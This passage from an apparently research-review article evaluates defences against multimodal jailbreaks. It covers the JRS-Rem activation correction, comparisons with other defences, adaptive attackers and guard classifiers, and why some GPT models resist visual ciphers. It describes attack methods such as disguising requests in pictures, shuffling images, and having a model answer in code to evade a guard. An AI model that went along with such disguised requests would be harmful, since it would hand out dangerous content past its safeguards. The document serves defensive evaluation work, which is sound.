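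Most of the tests used requests with openly harmful text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the defence cut the attack success rate on such HADES requests from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large part along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%, so the choice of direction matters.

Wei and colleagues also tested requests that were at least partly hidden. In the HADES and MM-SafetyBench versions, only the picture conveyed the harm. MML disguises the wording of a request shown in a picture, and SI-Attack shuffles both the text and the image. The table gives the ASR (%) without and with the defence.

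| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B | InternVL-Chat-19B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, harm only in the picture | 67.0 → 35.3 | 66.8 → 9.2 | 67.7 → 3.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench, harm only in the picture | 67.2 → 19.1 | 62.3 → 12.9 | 47.7 → 12.6 |
| MML, average of three versions | 66.6 → 9.3 | 54.5 → 4.2 | 27.6 → 10.5 |
| SI-Attack | 85.2 → 14.9 | 79.4 → 8.3 | 68.9 → 9.3 |

These reductions are large, especially since the researchers estimated the direction from openly harmful prompts. The model would often refuse openly harmful text without the picture, so undoing the picture's effect can restore the refusal. But there may be no refusal to restore when the text is harmless, so it isn't clear why the defence works on hidden requests.

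The correction might still make refusal more likely, or might stop the model from recovering the request. The scores don't separate these possibilities, because Wei and colleagues count every answer their judges don't rule harmful as a refusal. Grading misunderstandings separately from refusals would show whether the model had become safer or only worse at reading the attack.

Longer attacks could also be harder to stop. The defence acts only before the first token, and the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens. MIDAS makes models reason for far longer, so a model could start answering safely after the correction but still reach the harmful request much later, once it has solved the puzzles.

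The defence had little effect on ordinary picture questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions, stayed at 64.0, and its score on MM-Vet, a broader test, fell from 32.1 to 31.6. The ScienceQA score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, fell from 86.8 to 85.3. These tests contain few questions that look like attacks, so they don't show how the defence would treat a harmless cipher or shuffled picture.

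JRS-Rem adds two passes through the prompt, which take little time compared with writing a long answer. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so a developer could use it but a customer of a closed service couldn't. Wei and colleagues haven't tested it on models with more than 19 billion parameters.

They also compared JRS-Rem with four earlier defences. AdaShield adds an instruction to check the picture and text for harm. ECSO replaces the picture with a written caption, so that the model's safety training on text can apply. ShiftDC and CMRM adjust the model's internal activity in other ways. The table shows the ASR on LLaVA-1.5-7B when only the picture conveyed the harm, and the model's ScienceQA score, where higher is better.

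| Defence | HADES, ASR (%) | MM-SafetyBench, ASR (%) | ScienceQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| AdaShield | 35.2 | 45.8 | 39.5 |
| ECSO | 44.1 | 26.8 | 57.8 |
| ShiftDC | 60.4 | 38.3 | 64.1 |
| CMRM | 52.6 | 30.1 | 45.2 |
| JRS-Rem | 35.3 | 19.1 | 64.0 |

AdaShield matched JRS-Rem on HADES, but it lowered the model's ScienceQA score by more than a third. ECSO's results support the idea of a cross-modal alignment gap, since converting images to text made the model safer. But a caption would help less against an attack whose image shows only abstract symbols, because an accurate caption would just describe the shapes.

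### Training against hidden requests

Retraining could address the problem more directly. Azulay and colleagues recommend adding visual jailbreaks to safety training data. Liu and colleagues propose training models to review what they have reconstructed before they finish an answer. Neither team trained a model this way, so their papers contain no success rates for these ideas.

A fair test would train the model on some disguises, then test it on others and on harmless puzzles. A model that has seen thousands of ciphers might learn to refuse ciphers without learning to judge the requests hidden in them. It would then miss harmful requests hidden in a comic or a covered picture, and refuse harmless ciphers.

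### Attackers who know about the defence

The tests of Qwen3Guard and ShieldLM used attacks that researchers had designed to get past the model and had not adapted to the guard. The results therefore show how well a guard works before attackers respond to it. An attacker who knew about the guard could have the model answer in code.

Disguising the answer can make it worse, however. Cunningham and colleagues tested two text attacks that split up the request and disguise the output, using difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A guard can therefore be useful even if attackers can evade it, because the answers they get may be worse. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

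Attackers who tried to beat Anthropic's classifiers could change their methods after each failure. Against the older design, they found four methods that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. They found none against the final system in about 1,736 hours.

A good result in such a test holds only for the attackers who took part. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no method that worked on all eight questions against the system with two exchange classifiers. Expert attackers outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The original 2025 system also did well in its first tests, but further testing revealed the reconstruction and disguise attacks.

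Wei and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker with full access to the protected LLaVA-1.5-7B, the jailbreak direction, the threshold and the correction rule. The attacker used this access to optimise a patch of pixels to avoid triggering the defence. On 100 HADES requests, a patch made without knowledge of the defence succeeded 79% of the time on the unprotected model and 12% on the protected one. Patches made with full knowledge succeeded between 6% and 14% of the time.

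That result is encouraging for pixel attacks, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request. The defence measures only what the picture adds to the text. If role-play and pressure in the text already push the model towards compliance, as they do in MIDAS, removing the picture's contribution doesn't remove their effect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the defence doesn't address text-only jailbreaks. A stronger test would let the attacker change the text, the puzzle and the picture together.

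### Why some GPT models score low

GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of the visual ciphers, and GPT-5.1 resisted most of the tasks in MIR-SafetyBench. OpenAI may have trained these models to refuse such requests, a filter outside the model may have blocked them, or the models may have failed to decode them.

GPT-5.1 misunderstood almost none of the tasks, so failure to decode them doesn't explain its score. Decoding failures may explain part of GPT-5.2's results. GPT-5.2 misunderstood Azulay and colleagues' analogy riddles 14.1 percentage points more often when they were in pictures instead of text, which may be why the picture riddles succeeded less often.

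But GPT-5.2's resistance also depended on the subject. With text riddles, it complied with 59.3% of the requests for misinformation and none of those about chemical or biological harm. Qwen3-VL-32B complied with 68.4% of the chemical and biological requests, so the riddles were solvable. GPT-5.2 most likely recovered at least some of these requests without providing the harmful answer.

It is harder to tell whether training or a filter was responsible. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that first checks whether content concerns biology and then, if necessary, runs a classifier that uses more compute. Such a filter could account for some of the blocked requests about biological harm, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 also complied with only 12.1% of the text riddles about cybercrime, so training probably contributed too. Most of GPT-5.1's refusals explained the harm, which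 also suggests training played a part, because a filter would be more likely to return a stock message.

GPT-5's defences, whatever they were, rarely stopped StructBreak's diagrams. If a filter was checking the answers, it also let most of them through. OpenAI could measure how much each layer of defence contributes by running the same attacks with the outside filters switched off and recording whether the model decoded each request.
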